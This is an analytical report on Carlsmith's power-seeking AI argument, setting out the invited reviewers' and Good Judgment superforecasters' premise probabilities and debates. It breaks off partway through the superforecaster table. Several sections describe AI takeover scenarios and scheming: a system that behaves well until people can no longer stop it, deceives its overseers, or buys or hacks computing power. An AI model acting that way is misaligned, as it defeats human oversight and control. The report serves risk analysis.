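# Superforecasters' probabilities for the premises of the power-seeking AI argument

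## The six-premise argument and its author's estimates

Power-seeking AI is artificial intelligence that tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. Some researchers fear that advanced systems of this kind could permanently take control from humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) presented this fear as an argument with six premises. He gave each premise a probability and arrived at a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential, such as human extinction or, possibly, a future in which people survive but have no say over what happens.

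Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, wrote the report as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk among other causes. Twelve invited reviewers, mostly AI researchers and philosophers, published their own probabilities for the same premises. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to get estimates from superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report independently in 2022. They and 12 colleagues later made further forecasts as a team, and when that round closed in spring 2023, their overall estimate was 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's.

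A superforecaster is someone whom Good Judgment has recognised for top accuracy on short-range questions that it could later score. The title comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants gave probabilities for near-term events, and each forecast received a Brier score once the outcome was known. In its simplest form, this score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. The best performers earned the title, and they were the top of a larger pool, according to a copy of Good Judgment's own account on the reference site Longterm Wiki. This process selects for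 skill on questions that resolve soon, which may not carry over to questions about 2070. Superforecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### APS systems and practical PS-alignment

The argument concerns AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model can represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people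 and their surroundings.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game board. A thermostat does not plan. Writing a business plan on request does not by itself show that a language model plans in the relevant sense, because the model may not be choosing its words to advance an objective. Roughly, a system has strategic awareness if it could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or if someone tried to switch it off, and could use the answer in its planning.

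The capability threshold is lower than "human-level AI" or artificial general intelligence. A system could meet it in one powerful field while remaining poor at everything else, and so could a group of smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low, accepting that some APS systems would not be very threatening. A low threshold makes it more likely that APS systems will exist by 2070 but less likely that any given one could overpower humanity.

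The "PS" in "PS-alignment" stands for power-seeking. In the report's usage, misaligned behaviour is behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from a fault in the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, since its objective was the intended one. Carlsmith likens misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. Much misaligned behaviour poses no threat to humanity. He imagines a system that manages an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. That could do great harm, but the system is not trying to acquire anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers' attempts to remove it from the grid.

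A system is practically PS-aligned if it does not seek power in unintended ways on any input it would meet once deployed. Full PS-alignment requires this for every input that the laws of physics allow. A system with dangerous tendencies that are never triggered is practically but not fully PS-aligned. Developers can therefore achieve practical PS-alignment by giving a system better objectives, limiting its abilities, or controlling the conditions in which it works.

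The step from faulty objectives to power-seeking rests on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans towards the wrong objective and understands how power would help will by default have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith cites a rudimentary example from an OpenAI experiment in which software agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space. The agents learned to grab movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. He treats the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation that could have exceptions. For instance, training might produce systems that never consider plans to gain power. He also lists the hypothesis among the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead.

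### The six premises

All six premises carry the same deadline, 2070, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. **Timelines.** It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives.** There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** Building APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned is much harder than building ones that would not be, but that look attractive enough, at least on the surface, for someone to deploy.
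4. **High-impact failures.** Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, and the damage adds up to more than $1 trillion in 2021 dollars.
5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Several of the premises are easy to misread. The second uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people want tables, and the cheapest tables to make happen to be flammable, Carlsmith would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. So the premise can hold even if nobody wants planning, strategically aware machines for their own sake, as long as they are the cheapest way to get something people do want. The premise about alignment difficulty compares how hard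 it is to build aligned systems with how hard it is to build dangerous ones that people would still be tempted to use. Aligned systems might be quite hard to build, but the premise would still be false if the alternatives were plainly too dangerous to tempt anyone.

The trillion-dollar threshold applies to all the incidents combined, so no single disaster has to reach it. For scale, the report puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and that of Chernobyl at about $770 billion. Unlike the other premises, the sixth could not be settled by any observation. Someone may accept that AI systems will take over permanently and still think the resulting future could be valuable. Carlsmith is concerned with machines taking power from people who have lost control of them, and he does not assume that humans should always stay in charge.

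In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) states the same case in four parts: some AI systems become capable enough to pose the risk, some of those develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of these seek power, and the resulting disempowerment of humanity amounts to an existential catastrophe. This version is easier to remember but harder to forecast, because it has no dollar threshold and its only date is "the not-too-distant future".

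### How the figures combine

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Each figure after the first in the report is conditional on all the premises before it. A forecaster who thinks APS systems very unlikely by 2070 must still imagine a world that has them before answering the question about incentives, and could quite consistently answer 10% to the first and 90% to the second. The probability that all six premises hold is then a product:

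P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

The table applies this rule to Carlsmith's 2021 estimates. The last two columns are calculated from those estimates. The running product is the chance that every premise so far is true, and the final column is the chance that all the earlier premises are true but the current one is false.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product | Chance that the argument first fails here |
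|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the six premises' probabilities covers only one path to disaster. In a hypothetical example from an essay Carlsmith published in May 2023, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a coming AI model will be alarmingly capable, a 50% chance of doom if it is, and a 10% chance of doom if it is not. The overall chance of doom is 0.8 × 0.5 plus 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%, but multiplying along the main branch alone gives 40%. The six-premise product likewise leaves out catastrophes that power-seeking AI could cause even if one of the premises were false. Someone might release a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity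 without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might still be dangerous. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two to his total for such cases.

### The reasons for each figure

The report spends little time on the Timelines premise. The 65% is Carlsmith's personal forecast, which relies on studies by colleagues at Open Philanthropy, and he invited readers with other views to substitute their own number. He considered a model by Ajeya Cotra, which gave "transformative" AI a chance above 65% by 2070, and a survey of experts. The survey shows how unreliable such evidence was, because the experts' median answers about machines taking over all human work by 2066 ranged from 3% to above 50%, depending on the question's wording. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought a figure under 10% would be weirdly confident.

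The main argument for Incentives is that APS systems would be useful. Running a company or a research programme means choosing actions for their effects in a complicated and changing world, and a machine that cannot plan, or does not understand its situation, can do only part of that work. The available training methods might also favour planners, and planning might emerge unintentionally in systems built for something else, such as predicting text. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the valuable work without together amounting to an APS system. Carlsmith distrusted his own intuition here because people have often argued that a machine will need an ability if humans use it for the same task, and in his view such arguments have a poor record.

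Carlsmith explains the difficulty of alignment at the greatest length. He expected full PS-alignment to be very hard, especially if developers keep training systems by searching for ones that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling the objectives that form inside. He expected practical PS-alignment to be less difficult, because developers can select strongly against any power-seeking they observe in training, they may keep some control over a system's abilities and circumstances after release, and ordinary tests should reveal many faults before release.

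The premise also requires that misaligned systems still be attractive to deploy. One familiar way this could happen is deception, where a system behaves well until it is deployed. Carlsmith thought this was possible but rather specific, because the system must care about being deployed, stand to gain enough from it, and escape detection by people watching for deception. Even without deception, a system may be so profitable that its owners overestimate their ability to control it, or competition may push them to release a system they know to be doubtful. Carlsmith gave the premise a 40% probability.

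Given these premises, the 65% for High-impact failures follows fairly naturally. They assume that people are building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. The least careful of many developers will probably use them and put pressure on the rest. Carlsmith was also pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. He didn't put the figure higher because he expected warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people before the large ones arrive. For failures to cause a trillion dollars of damage, the world would have to have responded badly to those warnings. The systems might also be too limited to do so much harm, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale.

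Carlsmith gave Disempowerment 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control. If AI progress is gradual, people have time to react after the first expensive failures. But people who had let the damage get that high would already have shown that they handle the problem badly, and Carlsmith thought their prospects dire, though not hopeless. He gave Catastrophe 95% but said he had not thought about it very much.

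### Checks on the total

Because a long chain of premises may bias the total, Carlsmith reworded the argument to see whether his answer would hold. A shorter version has three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%); aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (35%); and the misaligned ones disempower humanity on a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the long version because the premise no longer assumes strong incentives, without which he thought fewer people would find a flawed system worth deploying.

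The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Every future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the short version must be at least as probable as the long one, but its estimate is 4.6% and the long version's is 5.1%. A final figure of about 23% instead of 20% would have removed the conflict. The discrepancy is small and well within the rounding, but it gives some idea of how precisely a careful person can estimate such probabilities.

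Carlsmith also reversed the argument, so that each premise states a way for things to go well. He gave the premises of the short positive version probabilities of 35%, 65% and 80%, and those of the long one 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Both versions imply a chance of about 95% of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Each figure is 100% minus the one for the matching negative premise, so the exercise could reveal an estimate that felt wrong when reversed, but it could not supply new evidence. He doubted that any of the rewordings did much to reduce bias, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

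The positive form makes it easier to see where his optimism came from, as the last column of the table shows. Of the 95 points of safety, 35 come from APS systems not arriving in time and 31 from alignment not being so difficult. Disempowerment has the same 40% probability as Alignment difficulty but contributes only 8 points, because the earlier premises already account for most of the safe futures. Someone who set both Timelines and Alignment difficulty to 100% and left the other four figures alone would get about 20%.

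The product is also sensitive to small changes in all six estimates. Subtracting ten percentage points from each lowers it to 1.6%, while adding ten to each, with Catastrophe capped at 100%, raises it to nearly 13%. When Carlsmith used what he considered low-end and high-end values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing values at random from ranges for each premise gave a narrower spread, but that method misses some of the ways in which errors on different premises could be correlated. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about that day.

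He had two broader doubts, which he tried to account for informally in his estimates. The first was that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. The second was that he mostly discussed AI risk with friends and colleagues who had come to the subject because it worried them, and he expected this to have influenced his judgement.

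Carlsmith also warned that he had not worded the premises precisely enough for the kind of forecasting done in prediction markets, where someone must eventually rule on whether a claim came true. Readers may disagree, for example, about how much harder "much harder" is or what makes an incentive strong. One person can interpret the terms consistently throughout the argument, but two people who give different figures for Alignment difficulty may be answering different questions. He thought the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 was less ambiguous than the premises leading to it. He gave numbers anyway because phrases such as "significant risk" would have told readers less about what he believed and given them less to disagree with. His warning also applies to the later exercise in which professional forecasters estimated probabilities for the same premises.

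### Revisions since 2021

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

Carlsmith explained the change in the May 2023 essay. A 5% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible implied a risk of about 8% in a world that had them. He imagined himself in that world, facing machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion, and could not believe that he would feel 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe. He expected to be much more frightened. The test is useful because it skips the intermediate premises and checks the conclusion directly. If Timelines stays at 65%, a total of 10% implies a risk of about 15% given such systems, roughly double the earlier figure.

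Carlsmith acknowledged in the essay that the change was awkward. Under the rules of probability, someone who assigns a claim a 5% probability should think it less than 50% likely that this figure will ever double, but his estimate more than doubled soon after publication. He allowed that worrying new evidence might have justified the increase, but he was equally willing to say that his first estimate had been wrong.

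Carlsmith has also written a shorter version of the argument. In *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, he announced it as forthcoming in an Oxford University Press collection, and it is in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). The blogger rileyharris (2023), who asked Carlsmith for comments on a digest of the piece, reports in *Summary* that Carlsmith's estimate in the shorter version is greater than 10% by 2070, the same threshold as in the May 2022 note.

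When Carlsmith published the superforecasters' results in October 2023, he reported that he had moved somewhat, though not heavily, toward their estimates, but he did not give a new overall probability. He compared their overall estimate of 1% with his 2021 estimate of 5%. His May 2022 estimate was more than ten times theirs.

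## The invited reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft report that Carlsmith had made public in April 2021. Ten of the reviews appeared that December in Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, for a total of twelve. Two of the reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

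When a reader asked why so few of the reviewers were mainstream machine-learning researchers, Carlsmith replied in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that learning what machine-learning researchers in particular thought had not been a priority. Open Philanthropy had approached some people because it expected them to have well-developed disagreements with him, in either direction. It also wanted to know how thoughtful people from other backgrounds would react, and it sent an open invitation to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University.

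Several reviewers already knew the argument and its author. Ben Garfinkel had commented on an earlier draft, as had Nate Soares and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. Such a group can supply informed reasons and reveal which premises divide people who have read the argument closely. It is not a representative sample of AI researchers or philosophers, so its median is weak evidence of what either profession believes. The spread of estimates also partly reflects the selection, since Open Philanthropy sought people who disagreed.

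### The questionnaire

Most of the reviewers filled in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. They summarised the argument, commented on each stage, and gave a conditional probability for each premise, then a probability for all six together. Open Philanthropy welcomed short answers and, because the premises were imprecise, asked only for a rough sense of how likely each one seemed.

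A footnote described how choices between lotteries can define such a subjective probability, even for an event that can happen only once. For example, someone who thinks Kanye West has less than a 10% chance of becoming the next president would rather have a lottery that pays $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than one that pays $10,000 if West wins.

The reviewers' estimates were not independent of Carlsmith's, because they had read his probabilities in the report and the form repeated all six just before asking for an overall estimate. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, wrote that 80% for Incentives seemed right and that he would "accept" Carlsmith's figures for Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. Of the eleven people who estimated Incentives, four gave exactly 80%, so the close match between their median and Carlsmith's figure is weak support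 for his.

### The twelve sets of figures

The table gives the figures from the spreadsheet in which Carlsmith summarised the reviews. The medians are calculated from it.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
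| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | none | 95%, given Timelines only | 95% for the last three premises together | – | – | above 77% |
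| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | above 99% (unclear) | 50% | none | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
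| **Median** | **70%** | **80%** | **57.5%** | **65%** | **50%** | **85%** | **2.75%** |

The medians exclude missing answers and count an answer such as "above 80%" as 80%. They include only Soares's Timelines and overall estimates, because he answered the three-premise version of the argument. Anonymous 2's Timelines answer could mean "above 99%" or "above 0.99%", and the lower reading would reduce that median to 65%. The same reviewer may have based their final answer on a misreading of the premise.

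With so few reviewers, one person can shift the results. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares also gave quick figures of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% for the six premises. Including his figures would raise the median to 65% for Alignment difficulty, 72.5% for High-impact failures, 57% for Disempowerment and 90% for Catastrophe.

The medians for the six premises multiply to about 8.9%, more than three times the median overall estimate, because reviewers doubted different premises. Wallace gave 10% for Timelines, Garfinkel gave 15% for Alignment difficulty, and Anonymous 1 gave 10% for High-impact failures. A single low probability greatly lowers a reviewer's overall estimate but barely changes the median for that premise. The mean of the overall estimates is about 17%, mostly because Soares and Kokotajlo gave high ones.

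Most overall estimates are close to the product of the reviewer's own figures. The main exception is Kokotajlo, whose figures multiply to about 44% although he put the total at 65%. Garfinkel kept his 0.4% but was surprised by it, because he had expected something closer to 2%. Soares and Lifland both thought Carlsmith's way of dividing up the argument pushed estimates down. Lifland objected in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that this division treats the task as avoiding catastrophe rather than reaching lasting safety.

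### Where the extremes come from

Soares's overall estimate is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Almost all of the gap between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two premises, Alignment difficulty at 0.1% and Disempowerment at 0.5%. Replacing both figures with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Thorstad's overall estimate to about 0.7%. When the figures appeared, one reader said they had guffawed at Thorstad's total. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, though some in the spreadsheet did seem ridiculous.

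Anonymous 2 also had a tiny total, because of a low probability for Disempowerment. The reviewer thought that Carlsmith had neglected the connection between misaligned AI and people misusing AI, and that misuse might provide early warnings that lead to better safeguards.

At the other end, Soares thought that if APS systems arrived by 2070, catastrophe was about 90% likely. Most of his hope was that they would arrive later. He observed that sceptics used to name specific things AI could not do, such as recognising images or playing Go, and that by 2021 they struggled to name any. His argument required only that alignment take longer than the gap between the first sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one recklessly, not that it be extraordinarily hard. He expected that period to be chaotic, with developers retraining a system until it stopped showing signs of planning to kill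 everyone and then carrying on. Carlsmith thought such plans would cause much more alarm, and he expected researchers to have years of experience with weaker APS systems first. Nanda, whose total was 9%, made the related criticism that Carlsmith treated deployment too much as a rational weighing of costs and benefits and paid too little attention to bias.

Some reviewers with low overall estimates were still considerably worried about what would happen if APS systems arrived. Wallace's overall estimate was 2%, mainly because he gave Timelines only 10%. Dividing the 2% by the 10% gives a 20% risk if APS systems do arrive, against about 8% for Carlsmith. Even so, Wallace gave Alignment difficulty only 30%, partly because he suspected that nobody could build APS systems without coming to understand their goals. For Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, the same calculation gives 2% or less, so their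 low overall estimates depend little on doubts about Timelines. The median across all twelve reviewers is about 10%, which is much closer to Carlsmith's 8% than their median overall estimate is to his overall estimate.

### Whether competition would keep AI in check

Aschenbrenner gave Disempowerment 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure, because he thought people could usually contain a misaligned system. Such a system would arrive in a world already full of capable AI, including narrow systems built for jobs such as cyber-defence. Aschenbrenner compared it to China, which he described as a misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Other powers keep China in check, and he expected the same of AI. A government could also intercept shipments of computer chips or bomb data centres. He also thought societies were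 far too cautious about new technology, as when regulators halted the Johnson & Johnson covid vaccine over very rare side effects. He thought containment could fail if one system suddenly leapt far ahead of the rest, or if many systems deceived people in the same way for years.

Carlsmith replied that AI systems could keep one another in check without protecting humans. People compete with each other, but chimpanzees are still powerless against them. He imagined several powerful systems, each maximising clicks on a different website and strong enough to hold off the others. If humans could not compete with any of them, the future would still be devoted to maximising clicks. To remain competitive, people would need aligned systems that kept pace with the misaligned ones, or some other advantage such as control over computing power.

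Carlsmith considered those other advantages temporary at best. A misaligned system could buy, hack or talk its way into more computing power, and once trained it would not need a large share of the world's supply to be dangerous. Owners who set one misaligned system to fight another would have to control their system's incentives, which is close to the problem they had failed to solve. They would also be tempted to give it more resources so that it won. He did not think the systems had to conspire, because if nobody had worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who built one would build a misaligned one.

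The chimpanzee comparison shows that competition between AI systems is not enough, but not that humans would fall behind. Whether they would depends on how much people could achieve with tools that lack planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith thought APS systems would probably do better in fields that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, but he agreed that this assumption was questionable and that it would be very reassuring if it were false. Levinstein, too, wanted more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned AI and to human advantages other than intelligence, but he still gave Disempowerment 50%.

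### Whether misaligned systems would seek power

Garfinkel accepted that most conceivable objectives would favour harmful ways of gaining power, but doubted that this made power-seeking likely in the systems people would actually train. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he imagined training a system never to harm anyone and never to walk through a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The building used for training has only one such door. In another building, the system still harms no one but uses the fire exits, because it had learned to avoid only that one door. Its behaviour is misaligned, but it is not seeking power. Carlsmith found the example useful and admitted that he needed to be clearer about objectives that are rules of conduct rather than outcomes to achieve.

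Another of Garfinkel's examples is a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on makes a vast number of journeys possible, so almost any preference about where the car ends up would favour starting it. But if people consistently penalise the car for starting, it will easily learn to stay still. Adding finer speed settings multiplies the possible journeys without making the training harder. Counting the objectives that favour power therefore does not show how likely training is to produce one of them.

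He also thought that technologies are more prone to some failures than to others. Engineers have to work hard to stop planes from crashing, but trousers explode only if someone fills the pockets with gunpowder. He argued that it was an open question which of these AI takeover resembles. People would have to reward increasingly terrible behaviour over a long period to train an assistant into a competent world-conqueror. Human evolution often rewarded violence, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder. He gave the Alignment difficulty premise a probability of 15%.

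Carlsmith worried less about developers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that came from bad motives. A system trained to do science might acquire the objective of learning as much as possible. If it realised that people would stop it from seizing resources now, it could behave well until they could no longer stop it. Training would then reinforce both its good behaviour and the scheming behind it. He said he would feel much better if he knew this would never happen.

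Carlsmith and Garfinkel also meant different things by planning. Carlsmith meant choosing actions by predicting their effects, whereas Garfinkel meant improving behaviour by learning from simulated experience. Garfinkel thought this kind of planning might add to the danger, because harmful strategies could develop inside simulations that nobody could inspect. He wrote in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the two still did not understand each other on this point, though further discussion there gave Carlsmith a clearer idea of what Garfinkel meant. Some of the gap between 15% and 40% may therefore come from their using different concepts.

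Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, went much further than Garfinkel. In his review he wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he has since developed the objection in two papers. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that even if power would help agents achieve many goals, it does not follow that they will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

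The 2024 paper examines mathematical results that supporters cite as evidence for instrumental convergence. One objection is that the proofs assume very little about how designers would choose a system's rewards, which is close to the lesson of Garfinkel's toy car. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) turns to the informal arguments. He points out that a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity as a result. Supporters need to show that misalignment will be severe, and he thinks their examples come from systems too simple to show this. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research.

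That answer is good evidence that the model recognised the plan as wrong. It is much weaker evidence about the case that worries Carlsmith, a system with strategic awareness that could gain something by hiding its aims. Thorstad's forecast also goes further than his papers, in which he argues that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking. Someone could accept that and still think a probability of one in a thousand for Alignment difficulty is far too confident. Carlsmith agreed that the argument depends heavily on instrumental convergence, and he told Garfinkel that "things are really looking up" if instrumental convergence is false.

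### Whether warning shots would help

Kokotajlo gave High-impact failures 90% and Disempowerment 95%. He thought much of the optimism about AI risk depended on warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways. He was also pessimistic about how well society would respond if they did occur.

Carlsmith discussed the same issue at length with Soares, who doubted that many systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If abilities improved quickly, developers might pass through the range between those two abilities before anything went wrong. Soares also expected people to fail to act on any warnings. He described covid as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would not even ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He thought AI research would be harder to restrain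 because of the money behind it.

Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling but thought the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were instructive too. If a rogue AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before anyone stopped it, he could readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but he thought such a narrow escape unlikely. Carlsmith had some sympathy with that view and was considering changing his estimate for Disempowerment to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and total loss of control. He had also warned Aschenbrenner that few systems would be frightening enough to cause a worldwide moratorium but too weak to take over.

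Anonymous 1 was optimistic about warning shots but gave Disempowerment 90%, almost as much as Kokotajlo. The two differed on High-impact failures, which Anonymous 1 put at only 10% because they expected smaller accidents to prompt corrections in time. If damage has passed a trillion dollars, those corrections have already failed, which leaves someone who was relying on them little reason for optimism. Anonymous 1 also rejected the comparison with climate change, because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems.

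Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate step in the argument. Garfinkel would have preferred to skip High-impact failures and estimate Disempowerment directly. He wrote to Open Philanthropy that a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a laboratory leak or political unrest, and that these would imply very different levels of danger. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without causing any damage.

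### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Aschenbrenner gave Catastrophe 50%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. He reasoned that people would fight hard against a system with terrible aims and would probably win, so a system that did take over would more likely be only slightly misaligned. It might maximise economic output and neglect opera. He compared the likely result to a victory for a political party one dislikes. He also thought AI systems might have better values than humans. Evolution is a crude process, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he saw no reason why training could not do the same.

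In most of the futures that satisfy the first five premises, Carlsmith expected people to try to stop the takeover and fail, rather than lose control because they cared too little to keep it. He also doubted that a small error in an AI system's values would have only small effects, since relentless pursuit of economic output could break the link between output and human welfare. He did not expect intelligence or training to lead a system to good values, and he questioned whether a system trained to maximise clicks would end up with anything like human morality. He accepted that someone pessimistic enough about humanity's own future would see less to lose.

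Aschenbrenner may have discounted twice for the possibility that disempowerment would not be catastrophic. He wrote that his 20% for Disempowerment already covered mostly catastrophic cases, but he then halved the total at the last step. Without that halving, his figures would give about 1% instead of 0.5%.

Tarsney and Garfinkel went below 95% for a different reason. Tarsney, who gave 80%, thought it plausible that if AI systems disempowered humanity, humans should have handed them power anyway. Garfinkel gave 75% and suggested that people who kept control might enslave AI systems, create ones that suffer, or allow far fewer of them to exist than would be morally ideal, in which case losing power by accident could be better. He was also unsure whether rule by a benevolent AI dictator would count as disempowerment if most people remained as free as they are now. Carlsmith thought it would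 not, provided that people could still direct large resources as they wished.

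## The superforecasters' independent reviews

Open Philanthropy chose its invited reviewers for what they might say about the argument, whereas Good Judgment's forecasters qualified through their record of accurate predictions on short-range questions. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-making fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over the funding when the exchange collapsed that November.

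Open Philanthropy's $231,000 contract covered the reviews of Carlsmith's report, as well as forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to end or permanently curtail humanity's prospects. That is $7,000 for each of the 33 people who eventually took part, including whatever Good Judgment kept for running the project. Open Philanthropy was paying outsiders to check the work of its own analyst, Carlsmith. Most of them gave much lower probabilities than he did, which makes it hard to suspect that the funder's views steered the result.

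Twenty-one superforecasters took part in the solo round, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. Ten called themselves AI experts and 11 were generalists. Each read and reviewed the report alone, so that no one could sway the others.

The superforecasters filled in nearly the same form as Garfinkel and most of the other invited reviewers. One new question asked whether the product of each forecaster's probabilities differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. It was added to check for a possible bias in the method. People who estimate a long chain of premises may forget to assume that the earlier ones are true, or may avoid very high probabilities, and either habit would make the product too low. Because the premises were loosely worded, one forecaster answered everything twice, using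 a different definition of "strategic awareness" each time.

The superforecasters had also seen Carlsmith's probabilities in the report, but only eight of their 123 numerical answers on the six premises match his exactly. On Incentives, four of the eleven invited reviewers who answered gave his 80%, compared with one of the 21 superforecasters. The superforecasters' figures are therefore better evidence than the reviewers' of what people conclude for themselves after reading the report, although all the superforecasters learned the argument from the same document.

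### The 21 sets of figures

The table gives the answers from the public spreadsheet, with the spreadsheet's medians in the last row. The 1% usually quoted as the superforecasters' estimate comes from the later team round.

| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Expert 1 | 80% | 90% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.000009% |
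| AI Expert 2 | 10% | 100% | 60% | 1% | 0.0% | 5% | 0.0% |
| AI Expert 3 | 90% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 98% | 7.7% |
| AI Expert 4 | 67.5% | 72% | 70% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
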